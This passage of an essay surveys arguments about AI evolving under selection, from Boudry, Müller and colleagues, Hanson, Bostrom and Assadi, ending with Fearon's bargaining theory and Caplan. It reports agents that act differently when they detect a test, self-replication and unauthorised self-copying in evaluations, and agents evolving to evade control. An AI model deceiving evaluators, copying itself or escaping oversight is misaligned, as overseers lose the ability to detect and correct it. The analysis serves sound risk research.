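This reply is more about who is to blame than about how much danger there is. It also weakens the comparison with domestication. Boudry and Friederich were reassured by the foresight of the people doing the selecting, but people who select unconsciously are not using foresight. A manager who keeps whichever agent recovers the most debt may be unknowingly selecting for agents that break the law.

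Developers who breed agents carefully could also fail. Müller and colleagues argue that as systems grow more complex, developers will have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. If an agent fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1 percent chance of revealing the fault. A thousand copies each doing a thousand tasks a day would fail this way about once a day.

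Deception makes testing even harder. Hendrycks compares a deceptive agent to the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions when it detected an emissions test. Boudry thinks it is too early to attribute deception to current language models, because they learned from human writing and will continue a story about a rogue AI the way such stories usually go. He adds that companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception is currently selected against. He also cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment, with newer models scoring higher on alignment tests. These scores are good evidence about behaviour the tests can detect, but weaker evidence about an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Selection against visible deception would not remove such an agent.

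### Reproduction without permission

Experiments have shown that programs can evolve without anyone selecting their traits. *Evolvable AI* discusses Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations, they have produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, and arms races. But Tierra runs in isolation from other computers, and its programs are very different from today's AI agents.

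The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, is closer to current practice. An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends largely on its results on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. Müller and his co-authors regard it as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that people chose both tests and that none of the agents reproduces on its own in the wild. He is right about this example, because the experiment demonstrates selection among language-model agents only by a standard that people set.

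Evidence on self-copying is more worrying. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that success on the separate skills needed for self-replication rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. The tests took place in controlled settings, and an agent that can perform each step may still fail to complete them all against real defences. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 paper as showing that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting, and a 2026 paper in which language models exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other machines without authorisation. They argue that an agent able to copy itself could start an ecosystem scenario, but they don't claim that evolution produced these abilities.

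Rana and Singh propose that auditors check five things: whether an agent can start new copies of itself, whether its prompts, memories or tools carry over to later versions, what introduces changes, what selects among them, and what access the agent has to the outside world. They give the example of Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. The system shows persistence and variation, but it is a single agent, not yet a population under selection. Under their proposal, developers of high-impact agents would have to keep records of each agent's ancestry and could not release any that acquired cloud computing on their own.

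| Premise | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents vary, and new versions resemble old ones | Holds |
| Some versions spread faster than others | Holds |
| People choose which versions to keep | Mostly holds, though for open-weight models the choosers are many and uncoordinated |
| Those choices favour docile agents | Plausible for behaviour that people can see, uncertain for behaviour they can't |
| Agents can copy themselves without permission | Shown in tests, according to Müller and colleagues |
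| Self-copying agents evolve outside human control | Forecast |
| The agents that win this competition are dangerously selfish | Forecast |

### If some agents went feral

Boudry thinks that some AIs will probably reproduce in the wild eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose, and he supports a ban on self-replicating agents. He accepts *Evolvable AI*'s warning that imperfect attempts at control would select for agents that evade them, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he notes that after centuries of effort humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

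In the debt collector example, if owners delete 20 percent of the loose copies every month, the loose type multiplies by 1.04 a month, compared with 1.10 for the strict type, and loses share. A stealthier variant that owners catch only half as often multiplies by 1.17 and gains share. Starting from one stealthy copy for every 999 strict ones, the stealthy type would need a little over nine years to become as common as the strict type. Owners would have that time to improve their detection, or less if the agents multiplied faster, though each improvement would favour whatever still escaped it.

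Boudry expects a long arms race of this kind rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses have been adapting for decades, some by rewriting their own code, and defenders have kept up well enough to avoid disaster. A commenter on his essay adds that feral dogs keep many domestic traits and are still more likely to lick people than bite them. AIs descended from docile ones might likewise keep some docility.

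Boudry and Müller's group also disagree about how close the danger is. Müller's group warned of a "Wuhan moment", comparing the escape of evolving AI to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Boudry objects that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been under human selection. Müller's group replies that they were comparing the opportunities for prevention. They argue that scientists already knew the routes by which new animal viruses could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have limited them.

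Boudry argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. He admits in a footnote that humans are an exception, because they helped wipe out several species of large animals. He says those animals were no match for human intelligence, whereas feral AIs would face benign, domesticated AIs working for people. His argument depends on the domesticated AIs staying under control as they become more capable, which Müller and his co-authors doubt.

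## Robin Hanson's case for accepting that descendants will differ from us

Hanson's forecast about ems concerns one technology. He also has a more general argument, which covers AIs of any design and biological humans too. It holds that our descendants will have values we would find strange, and that trying to prevent this would do more harm than good. He has made the argument in pieces, in blog posts and interviews since 2009. Assembled, it runs roughly like this:

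1. Farming replaced foraging, and industry replaced farming, without anyone choosing it, and people's values changed greatly each time.
2. Values would go on changing greatly even if nobody built AI.
3. The usual reasons for fearing what AIs will want apply to any descendants who change, so fear of AI is largely fear of the future.
4. Only a government strong enough to control the whole civilisation could stop the change.
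5. Such control would be worse than the change.
6. So people should accept that their descendants will differ from them.

Most of Hanson's case is history or forecast, but his claim that control would be worse also depends on what one wants. In Info-Tech's interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he says he would like people to be alive and to find their lives about as worthwhile as most humans ever have, and would like there to be far more of them, spread over more of space. He doesn't much mind whether they share his culture. The interview's title is harsher than his view, since he says it would be "pretty bad" if AI killed off humans.

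### Farming as the precedent

In Hanson's account, foragers replaced other primates, farmers replaced foragers, and industrial societies replaced farmers. He sees no reason why the next more capable form should not replace industrial societies in turn. Assadi uses farming as an example of an evolutionary future. It is the clearest case of a change that nobody chose, since foragers who refused to farm lost their land.

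Skeletons show signs that early farming harmed people's health. In many regions early farmers were shorter than the foragers before them, and more of them had the grooves in their tooth enamel that form when hunger or illness interrupts a child's growth. The evidence has a known bias, because bones change only in people who live with an illness for some time, so an unmarked skeleton may belong to someone who died quickly. But height and teeth both indicate worse health in many places, and the population grew even where health got worse.

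Hanson draws a more comforting lesson from the same history. When his interviewer raised the fear that AI might benefit six men in the United States and perhaps two in China, Hanson answered that earlier transitions had included large groups. He guesses that about 10 percent of early humans belonged to the line that expanded. When farmers moved into a region, about half of the new farming population were incomers and half were locals who had taken up farming. Industry began in northern Europe and eventually spread to most of the world.

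These rough figures are evidence against the idea of six winners, but we can infer little about welfare from them. A forager who took up farming counts as having made the transition, even if his children grew up shorter and sicker than he did.

Hanson also thinks that people from thousands of years ago would admire our possessions but feel that we had betrayed their gods and thrown away traditions they thought essential. We still accept them as our ancestors. He expects AI descendants to look back on us in the same way and to see themselves as human, whatever we think of them.

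Hanson is probably right that successors tend to approve of the changes that produced them. But their approval is poor evidence that the changes were good, because people judge the past by the values they inherited. For example, a society descended from conquerors would approve of the conquest.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, partly agrees with Hanson. He also thinks that no generation so far has controlled the future. If that is right, people who object to AI because it would end our control over the future are objecting to the loss of something nobody has ever had. But past generations' lack of control doesn't show that control is impossible, and a generation without control can still prevent particular disasters.

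### Why values would change without AI

In *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that selection favours creatures that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. Humans don't think of themselves this way. They have many habits and desires that used to lead to descendants, and they understand these desires poorly. In a varied and changing world, a creature that knew it wanted descendants could better work out how to have them. So with enough further evolution, Hanson expects our descendants to hold this value knowingly. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

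The prediction covers both biological and artificial descendants, and Hanson thinks institutions would change how the predicted outcome comes about, but not the outcome itself. If a democratic world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those good at influencing that government. Under an autocrat, it would favour those good at winning the autocrat's approval.

Selection pressure applies to good works too. Suppose someone builds a useful bridge and, as a result, leaves fewer descendants or fewer people who copy their way of life. The bridge helps everyone, but fewer people will be inclined to build the next one. Hanson asks whether civilisation is better off with more such acts today and fewer later. He allows for the reply that some acts are worth doing even if they become rarer. A person may be content to pursue their values with the resources they have, provided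 they accept that people like them will become a smaller share of the future.

Hanson has since weakened the forecast. In *More On Evolved Values*, he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression. Some part of a future mind may know that it wants descendants, but the part that talks to others has reason to claim nicer motives. In a note added to the 2021 post, he also conceded that there may be many stable outcomes, and that in some of them reproducing as much as possible also serves other values. He doubts that anyone could maintain the right conditions for long.

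Hanson argues that the present is unusual. His 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time* predicts that incomes will eventually fall to near subsistence unless strong central controls prevent it, but that our descendants will be "basically happy". He expects them to have much in common with our distant hunting ancestors, who also lived near subsistence in a vast and fragmented world. We live between the two in what he calls a "dream time", rich enough to survive acting on false beliefs and on values that don't help us reproduce. A later post, *dreamtime drift*, quotes his point that groups such as the Hutterites, a communal Christian sect, already grow much faster than the rich societies around them.

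All this supports the claim that values will change, but it doesn't show when. Selection for a slight advantage can take thousands of years, and a forecast that holds "with sufficient further evolution" doesn't specify how much of the change will happen before AI arrives.

### Does the case against AI prove too much?

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, applies the argument to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone. He paraphrases their reasoning as follows. People cannot predict much about what a mind will want in new circumstances from how evolution or training produced it. Nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. Likewise, nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are far more powerful, and most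 of the things they might want would lead them to kill us. Minds that feel joy are also rare among possible minds, so the AIs would not enjoy the world they had taken.

Hanson replies that this reasoning isn't specific to AI. It would also apply if we divided all future creatures that will change through selection or training into a small "us" and a big "them". We can't predict what they will want, and they will be stronger, so by the same logic they will kill us and we must prevent them from existing. And since neither group would be happy, it would hardly matter. Few people accept this about their great-grandchildren, so he concludes that something is wrong with the reasoning.

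Hanson suggests three places to look for the mistake. Joy may be common among minds. Past training may partly predict later wants. And people may not have to get everything right at the start, because they could have a long time to watch how AIs behave and reward the behaviour they like.

The comparison depends on how closely AIs resemble human descendants. Our great-grandchildren will have human bodies and brains and will grow up among people, whatever they come to believe, while a new kind of mind may share none of this. Hanson knows the objection that human desires are less pliable than those of AIs, but he sees little difference, since culture makes humans very pliable too. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares think culture matters little compared with DNA. The historical record supports him on religion, politics and sexual morality, which have varied widely. But across these differences,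 parents have usually loved their children and people have usually enjoyed food and company. Someone can therefore believe that culture is powerful and still think that it works within limits that a trained machine doesn't have.

Readers of Hanson's post on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how predictable the results of training are. Falk Lieder thought that a taste for sucralose was predictable, because evolution gave animals rough detectors for useful things such as sugar, and a rough detector also responds to similar things that didn't exist when it evolved. If so, developers might be able to predict comparable errors in AIs and guard against them. Erich Grunewald answered that this works for sweeteners but not for poetry, monasticism or chess, which nobody could have predicted from natural selection. Lieder's theory may predict that an AI's wants will go wrong somewhere without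 predicting where, which a developer needs to know.

### Speed

Some of the people Hanson talked to accepted his summary but said AI differs because it might change faster. He answers that cultural change is also fast, and that he doesn't see why clock time should matter. He cares about how fast things change relative to the events that the creatures involved experience.

Whether cultural change is gradual depends on who is experiencing it. If AIs thought and acted a hundred times as fast as people, a century of change in their culture would feel gradual to them but take only one calendar year. A human legislature that needed two years to pass a law would be responding to conditions that were, for the AIs, two centuries out of date.

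In the Info-Tech interview, Hanson says that society usually limits how fast technology can change, because its parts have to grow together. But fast-growing parts can also stop relying on a slow one. Subsistence farmers didn't hold up the Industrial Revolution, because industry found other ways to get food. So he advises people to worry less about whether the world can handle rapid change and more about whether they can.

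In a debate with Hanson on Overcoming Bias many years ago, Yudkowsky argued that a single weak machine in a basement might become powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. Hanson conceded that if this could happen, people would have to prepare far more carefully, because they could not watch and adjust. He thought the scenario unlikely then and still does. He expects the current wave of AI to triple spending on software without replacing most workers, and he doubts that it will be the last wave before AIs can do everything.

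Hanson's calm therefore depends largely on an empirical prediction that AI will develop gradually and in many hands. If it does, the comparison with earlier transitions is fair and there will be time to correct mistakes. If it develops suddenly, Hanson agrees with his critics about the consequences, regardless of his views on changing values in general.

### Descendants or rivals

Hanson also thinks people are so afraid of AIs because they put them in the wrong category. He says in the interview that evolution made us suspicious of rivals who live alongside us, even cousins who closely resemble us, but indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. People who worry about AI picture an alien fleet on its way from another star. By his account, a descendant in Darwinian theory is something in the future that shares features with you because you caused it to. He argues that AIs that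 inherit our language, knowledge and habits are literally our descendants in this sense.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this criticism in a 2024 essay, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* To "other" a group is to treat it as alien and threatening because it is different. As Carlsmith reconstructs it, the charge is that people who worry about AI do this to AIs and want too much control over the values that will shape the future. He finds parts of the charge implausible but thinks Hanson has identified a real discomfort.

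One way to test the charge is to imagine a human in the AI's place. Most people would resist a human dictator who planned to kill everyone else because they would fear what he would do, even if they didn't think of him as alien. Other worries do depend on how AIs differ from us. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to feel no joy. If Hanson is right that joy is common among minds, the predicted loss would be smaller, but it would still include the deaths.

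A descendant can also be a rival. Hanson points out that AIs capable of competing with us don't exist yet, and will exist only if we make them. But people alive then would have to share the world with them. Parents' indulgence toward their children evolved in a species whose children rarely kill their parents, so it's a poor guide to a new kind of descendant. Hanson's definition of a descendant is also so broad that it would include a machine trained on human writing whether or not it cared about people.

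A related objection is that cultural change replaces ideas, whereas an AI takeover would replace people. Grandparents may dislike their grandchildren's opinions, but they usually die of old age, and the grandchildren usually look after them first. Some foragers, however, died because farmers took their land. That makes the precedent a more accurate forecast, but not a more reassuring one. People who regret the killing of foragers can accept that diets and religions change and still want to prevent such killing from happening again.

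Hanson hopes that shared law, finance and government would protect humans from robbery by AIs, as he hopes they would with ems (emulated human brains). He believes the danger would be greater if AIs lived apart with their own institutions. This is advice about how to steer the transition, which is hard to reconcile with simply accepting whatever comes.

### The price of preventing change

*On Evolved Values* describes one way to keep our descendants from differing from us, which is to stop evolution or nearly stop it. A strong government would have to enforce this across the whole civilisation, and it would work only until the civilisation met aliens who had kept evolving. Hanson fears that such a civilisation would slowly rot, and he doesn't think the result would be worth it.

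Over the past decade, Hanson has become more worried about a world system competent enough to enforce strict rules everywhere. It is now his biggest fear for the future, partly because of a puzzle he calls the Great Filter. There may be 10²⁴ planets on which life could have begun and then spread visibly across space, yet we see no sign of it, so something must make the path from dead matter to a spreading civilisation extremely hard. If obstacles already behind us account for a factor of 10²² and those still ahead for a factor of 10², our descendants have a 1 percent chance of spreading. Hanson finds it hard to think of a disaster that would permanently stop life on Earth from spreading, because other animals could develop a civilisation over the next billion years. A stable world government that banned expansion seems more likely to him. An AI that killed every human and then settled the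 galaxy would not be part of the filter, because a civilisation from Earth would still have spread.

This ranking depends on how much someone cares about size. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now, or about what kind of life fills the galaxy, could fear the murderous AI much more than the cautious government. Hanson has said both would be bad, and he doesn't claim that the filter settles which is worse.

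In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives a different reason against central control. He argues that humanity's shared values have been drifting fast, so they are "not so precious", and that it would be a mistake to build a world government to protect them from dangerous competition, as futurists often want. This drift shows how hard it would be to keep those values, but it doesn't show that they aren't worth keeping, since a value can be worth keeping even if it is recent and fragile.

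The argument also depends on a starker choice than the one we face. In the same post, Hanson accepts that people in future societies will enforce norms, and that some of these may reduce real harm from excessive competition. He also thinks regulation does least damage when it responds to a concrete harm that keeps happening, such as car crashes or deadly drugs. He therefore accepts some limits on competition, provided that selection stays strong. Waiting until something has gone wrong repeatedly makes sense for car crashes but would fail for an accident that nobody survived, so it matters here too how sudden the change will be.

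### What Hanson wants to correct

Even in 2009, Hanson did not treat the future as fixed. In a passage of his dream-time essay that First Things quoted in *The Delusional Future of Free Association*, he wrote that history may hang on "a few crucial coordination choices" about issues such as global warming, nuclear weapons or "rampaging robots". Those choices could permanently change the options open to our descendants, for better or worse.

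Hanson's main concern today is what he calls cultural drift. People pass on much of what they know and value by copying one another, and for most of history selection kept this copying useful, because cultures with bad habits lost out to their neighbours. Hanson thinks this correction has stopped working. In the Info-Tech interview, he pictures cultures as a cloud of points that has to stay inside a moving region. Points inside the region grow and split, while those outside shrink and die. Four factors determine whether the cloud can keep up with the region, and he thinks all four have worsened.

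| What matters | Three centuries ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands, of about a thousand people each | A few, with one shared culture among the world's elites |
| Strength of selection | Famine, disease and war destroyed failing cultures | Wealth, health and peace keep them alive |
| Speed at which conditions change | The world economy doubled about every 1,000 years | It doubles about every 20 years |
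| Change from within | Villages tried to stay the same | Activists seek change and win praise for it |

Hanson argues for variety with an analogy from biology. Large, connected habitats such as the open ocean have species with large populations, and selection works well within each one. Small, broken-up habitats such as rivers, rainforests and coral reefs have many species with small populations, which gives selection more designs to choose between. He says more of today's life came from the broken-up habitats. Likewise, a world with few cultures should be good at improving technology and business, which vary within a culture, but bad at correcting the norms that everyone in a culture shares.

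Hanson's clearest evidence of drift is falling fertility. He finds it bizarre for a species to shrink in times of peace and plenty, though he admits that other signs of drift are harder to be sure about. If the trend continues, he expects innovation to slow and insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), to take over. By his figures, these groups have doubled every 20 years for a century. He says Christians grew at the same rate for three centuries in the Roman Empire, which would be a 33,000-fold increase. A group of one million growing at this rate would pass eight billion in about 260 years. Few groups keep it up. Hanson thinks these groups might develop the same problem as they became larger and richer, so several civilisations could rise and fall before one solved it.

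Here he sounds much less relaxed about change. The successors might reject democracy, gender equality and open inquiry, and he says people should be sad about that even if someone rediscovered these things thousands of years later. The Trajectory's interview with him, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, includes the warning that today's world order will probably collapse without a radical change of course. In *Staying Like Foragers* he calls the fall of our civilisation likely but sees "a chance to save a lot".

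Hanson can consistently accept that values will change and want some of today's values to survive. But many people who worry about AI want the same thing, so he can't dismiss their wish as mere fear of the future. He differs from them over the means. He thinks something unusual can be preserved for long only by combining it with habits that help a culture compete, and that capitalism is now the strongest force keeping habits competitive. His suggestions include for-profit governments and investors who pay parents to raise children in return for a profit.

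Hanson applies the same remedy to AI. AIs free to multiply would end the shortage of people, if one counts them as people. But if they all inherited one world culture, they would have too little variety, and their culture might drift as well. Hanson thinks people could make this worse by loving AIs so much that they protect them from capitalists, or by fearing them so much that they forbid them to develop their own cultures. He would rather people left AIs alone and let capitalism run the AIs' world, including its government and reproduction. So he would deliberately strengthen the competitive selection that Hendrycks wants to restrain. He would need to answer Ely and Szentes's model, which gives a reason to doubt that a world run for profit would keep room for human beings.

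## What it would take to stop selection

Hanson would strengthen competition among AIs. Bostrom, by contrast, argued in 2004 that if competition leads to a terrible outcome, people can avoid it only by taking control of their own evolution, which requires a singleton. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that fitter agents would displace eudaemonic ones, the conscious agents that still devote some effort to things like art and friendship. If only some people choose the eudaemonic life, the others outgrow them. Bostrom's two possible remedies are to stop the fitter types from arising or to change the fitness function to favor eudaemonic traits.

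### Keeping unwanted types from arising

Technology could prevent most accidental mutations. Before running a copy of an em, someone could check several times that it matches the original. Engineers could encrypt a machine's control system so that almost any random change would destroy it.

New types can also arise without copying errors. Ems who combine modules from different minds may produce a mind nobody predicted. Even an unmodified person may grow up, or hear a new idea, and decide to put expansion before everything else. To rule this out, a society would have to ban experiments, enhancement and social reorganisation. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized" world would be undesirable in itself.

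The population may also contain the unwanted types from the start. Some people alive today would upload themselves if they could, make many copies and gladly give up leisure to make more. A few would be enough, just as one lawless debt collector among 100 was enough to produce a lawless majority. Prevention would work only if these people disappeared, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to achieve that. He therefore gives prevention a supporting role, such as through laws against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

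### Changing which traits pay

Bostrom argues that the way a society is set up partly determines who is fit, so he rejects the complaint that changing the fitness function would mean helping the unfit. A government could ban ems from outsourcing their thinking to rented modules, but this would greatly reduce economic output. He prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that do their own thinking. Ems would then outsource only where it brought the greatest returns, and the government could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive.

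The tax could be quite low. Suppose the eudaemonic agents own a tenth of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 4 percent a year while the outsourcers' grows by 6 percent. If the government takes 0.2 percent of the outsourcers' wealth each year and gives it to the eudaemonic agents, both groups' wealth grows by 5.8 percent and their shares stay fixed. If the eudaemonic agents owned half of all wealth, keeping their share fixed would take a yearly tax of 1 percent of the outsourcers' wealth.

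The policy doesn't require eliminating non-eudaemonic agents. Robots without feelings could own property and still make eudaemonic agents better off, if they added enough to total resources. Bostrom worries only about types that leave less room for eudaemonic life.

Bostrom doubts that a free market would preserve eudaemonic life, even if the people who value it could pay for it themselves. The fitter agents might rob the others, openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Some eudaemonic agents, or their offspring, would also come to prefer growth, and their numbers would shrink unless as many agents converted the other way. Finally, the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good. A million people may want it to exist in the distant future, but nobody pays because each knows that a single contribution makes almost no difference.

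### Why selection returns one level up

A single country could pass these taxes and subsidies, but it would then have to compete with countries that didn't. In the example, the country that keeps a tenth of its wealth with eudaemonic agents grows by 5.8 percent a year, while a rival made up entirely of outsourcers grows by 6 percent. Selection now acts on countries, and the eudaemonic country shrinks as a share of the world, loses its independence or repeals its policy. Bostrom adds that a government that foresaw this might give up the policy long before it had to.

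How soon this happens depends on how much the policy slows growth. If annual growth rates differ by 0.2 percentage points, two countries that start out equal would take about 2,300 years to reach a ratio of 99 to 1. If eudaemonic agents hold half the wealth, the gap is 1 percentage point and the time falls to 460 years. Both periods are long by the standards of human politics, and a local policy that slows growth only slightly could achieve a lot in them. But if the whole economy ran a hundred times as fast, as an economy of ems might, 2,300 years would become 23.

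A singleton has no rivals, so it can adopt a policy that slows its growth. Bostrom considers whether eudaemonic agents could instead fight for their share without a singleton. They might ally with some of the fitter agents, and if future minds could commit permanently to an ally, those on the winning side would remain safe. He replies that the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton, which people could have created without the war.

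A singleton that settles space can't easily police a colony many light years away. Bostrom suggests giving all colonists a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on, and delaying settlement until this works reliably.

His definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a stable alliance of leading powers, so his conclusion is less drastic than it sounds. He treats what to promote today as a separate question, because a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

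### Three conditions, any of which might be enough

Assadi lists three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a strong defensive advantage, which means that resources are much easier to hold than to seize.

A world government could use its monopoly on force to forbid practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. Such a government might form by consent, perhaps under some future religion or ideology. Assadi notes that an observer in the year 600 wondering who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have considered Persia and Byzantium but would not have foreseen the rise of Islam.

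It might also form by conquest, if one country's economy pulled far ahead. By Assadi's figures, the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. He suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 percent to, say, 95 percent. But Britain's output grew about 17 times as much as the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15 percent to only about 75 percent. Reaching 95 percent would require outgrowing the rest about 108-fold. Even that might not be enough, because a poor country with nuclear weapons can be very hard to conquer.

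Bostrom thought in 2005 that a singleton would probably form eventually, because human organisation has grown from bands to city-states to nations and international bodies. Assadi sees the same trend but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

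Strong multilateral coordination would achieve the same result without a ruler. Assadi takes an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot along every day, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. Enforcement was easier for them than it would be for AI developers, because a boat in the wrong place is easy to see.

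Coordination might get easier if people's values converged, or if people became richer and so had less to gain from taking more. Assadi warns that people's tendency to be satisfied with what they have is a fact about present human psychology. Selection could weaken it, because agents who are never satisfied have more reason to expand.

No agreement would be needed if defence were easier than attack. While farmers took over the continents, foragers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept their way of life because ships could not yet reach them. Space might one day offer similar protection. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, and a society that had kept its values until then could safely live by them.

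Only the defensive advantage adds to Bostrom's list, because he would count a lasting worldwide agreement as a singleton. It also protects less than the other two, because it secures only what its owner already holds, while unclaimed territory still goes to whoever expands fastest. If the advantage arrived late, it would protect whatever selection had produced by then.

### A lower bound on the probability

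Assadi turns the three conditions into a calculation:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no defensive advantage | neither)

The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor is the probability that coordination fails if there is no world government. Someone who puts each factor at 0.5 gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. The result is a lower bound because meeting a condition doesn't guarantee success. A world government might collapse or permit the competition, or its leaders might not know enough to foresee the effects of their policies.

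If the three factors are equal, the bound falls below 1 percent only when each is under about 0.22. Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future takes a specific set of very confident beliefs. This slightly overstates the confidence required, since being 79 percent confident of success at each stage is enough to bring the bound below 1 percent.

But the stages are not independent. If countries fail to form a world government because they don't trust one another, they will probably also fail to coordinate without one. If this raises the second factor from 0.5 to 0.8, the bound rises from 12.5 to 20 percent.

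The formula assumes that if none of the three conditions holds, an evolutionary future is certain. Assadi mentions evidence that could count against this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he thinks puts them at a competitive disadvantage, and constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without obviously being the most competitive options. He answers that the present is unusual. Wealth lets societies make uncompetitive choices, and technology changes too quickly for selection to finish sorting institutions before circumstances change again, but both the wealth and the rapid change may be temporary.

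Someone only 80 percent convinced by this answer should multiply the bound by 0.8, which lowers it from 12.5 percent to 10 percent. Assadi makes a similar adjustment for the chance that humanity dies out or loses power to uncontrolled AIs first. If that chance is 20 percent, the bound falls from 10 percent to 8 percent.

### Why rational parties fail to agree

Even if nearly everyone dislikes where competition is heading, they may be unable to agree to stop it. Assadi bases his explanation on the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asked why states fight when both sides could avoid the losses of war by settling beforehand.

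Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100, A would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one.

The countries may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. If A and B each believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning, each demands at least 60 and no division will satisfy both. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew more about both armies. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply announced its chances, and explaining the plan of attack could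 have ruined it.

The countries may also be unable to commit to an agreement. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is betrayed doesn't live to retaliate.

An advantage to striking first can therefore leave no settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose A wins 75 percent of the time if it attacks first, but only 45 percent if B does. Attacking is worth 65 to A after subtracting the 10 that each side loses by fighting, so A needs at least 65 to keep the peace. B would win 55 percent of the time by attacking, which is worth 45 after the same loss, so it will leave A at most 55, and no division meets both demands. If attacking first instead lowered A's chances to 50 percent, and being attacked raised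 them to 70, any settlement giving A between 40 and 80 would hold.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every settlement, since Europe's leaders had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks these advantages more often narrow the range of acceptable settlements, which makes other obstacles harder to overcome. For Assadi's calculation, defensive technology can therefore help in two ways, by protecting those who stay out of the competition and by making agreements easier to keep.

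An agreement to restrain selection would face both of Fearon's problems. Each party would need to know how many agents the others were copying and what those agents could do, and to trust that the others wouldn't break the agreement once they were strong enough. The agreement would also have to include more than two parties, and a single group that refused to join could grow at the expense of all the others.

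### What AI could change

AI might ease the information problem. Negotiators could use AI assistants to work through complicated deals and predict their consequences. Assadi also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a country might use something like this to show that its nuclear forces could survive an attack, without revealing where they are. Reliable lie detectors, if anyone invents them, could show whether a leader intends to fight.

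One proposal for solving the commitment problem is escrow, in which countries would deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they broke the agreement. If cheating gains a country $10 billion and inspectors catch half of all cheats, the deposit must exceed $20 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. Better inspection reduces the sum needed. But no deposit would deter a country that expected cheating to give it lasting control of the world, since it could afford to lose the money or might take it back.

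A more speculative idea is that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement without further orders. Each side would have to be sure the other hadn't tampered with the design. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest, which rewards harmless-looking programs that hide malicious code, asked entrants to write nuclear disarmament software that appeared to check whether an object was a real warhead but would also approve fakes. The winning program changed how many bytes it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass. A country using it could have taken credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Assadi notes that a programming language that allows formal proofs might have blocked this trick, though the parties could still misread what their shared program would do.

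Some writers expect very advanced AIs to avoid these difficulties altogether, because they could show each other their code and rewrite themselves so that they had to keep their promises. Someone confident of this could reasonably think an evolutionary future very unlikely. Assadi isn't convinced, because if future systems resemble today's, their behaviour will depend on huge numbers of learned parameters, which may be about as hard for them to read or edit as our brains are for us. He allows that AIs might redesign themselves to be more transparent because transparency helps them cooperate. But better technology could also make deception more effective, and he thinks it is too early to be confident about which effect will be stronger.

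AI could also make both of Fearon's problems worse. Inspectors can count missiles or measure a data centre, but they can't learn from this what the software inside can do. And if a lead in AI could bring lasting dominance, the party about to gain that lead could hardly make a believable promise to hold back afterwards. Verification tools would therefore do the most good if they arrived before anyone gained such a lead.

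### A tyranny with no rivals

Caplan (Econlib, 2008) estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He called this a guess and said he had never lost sleep over it. But he warned that exaggerated fears of other disasters could become the excuse for a world government, which might then be the greater threat.

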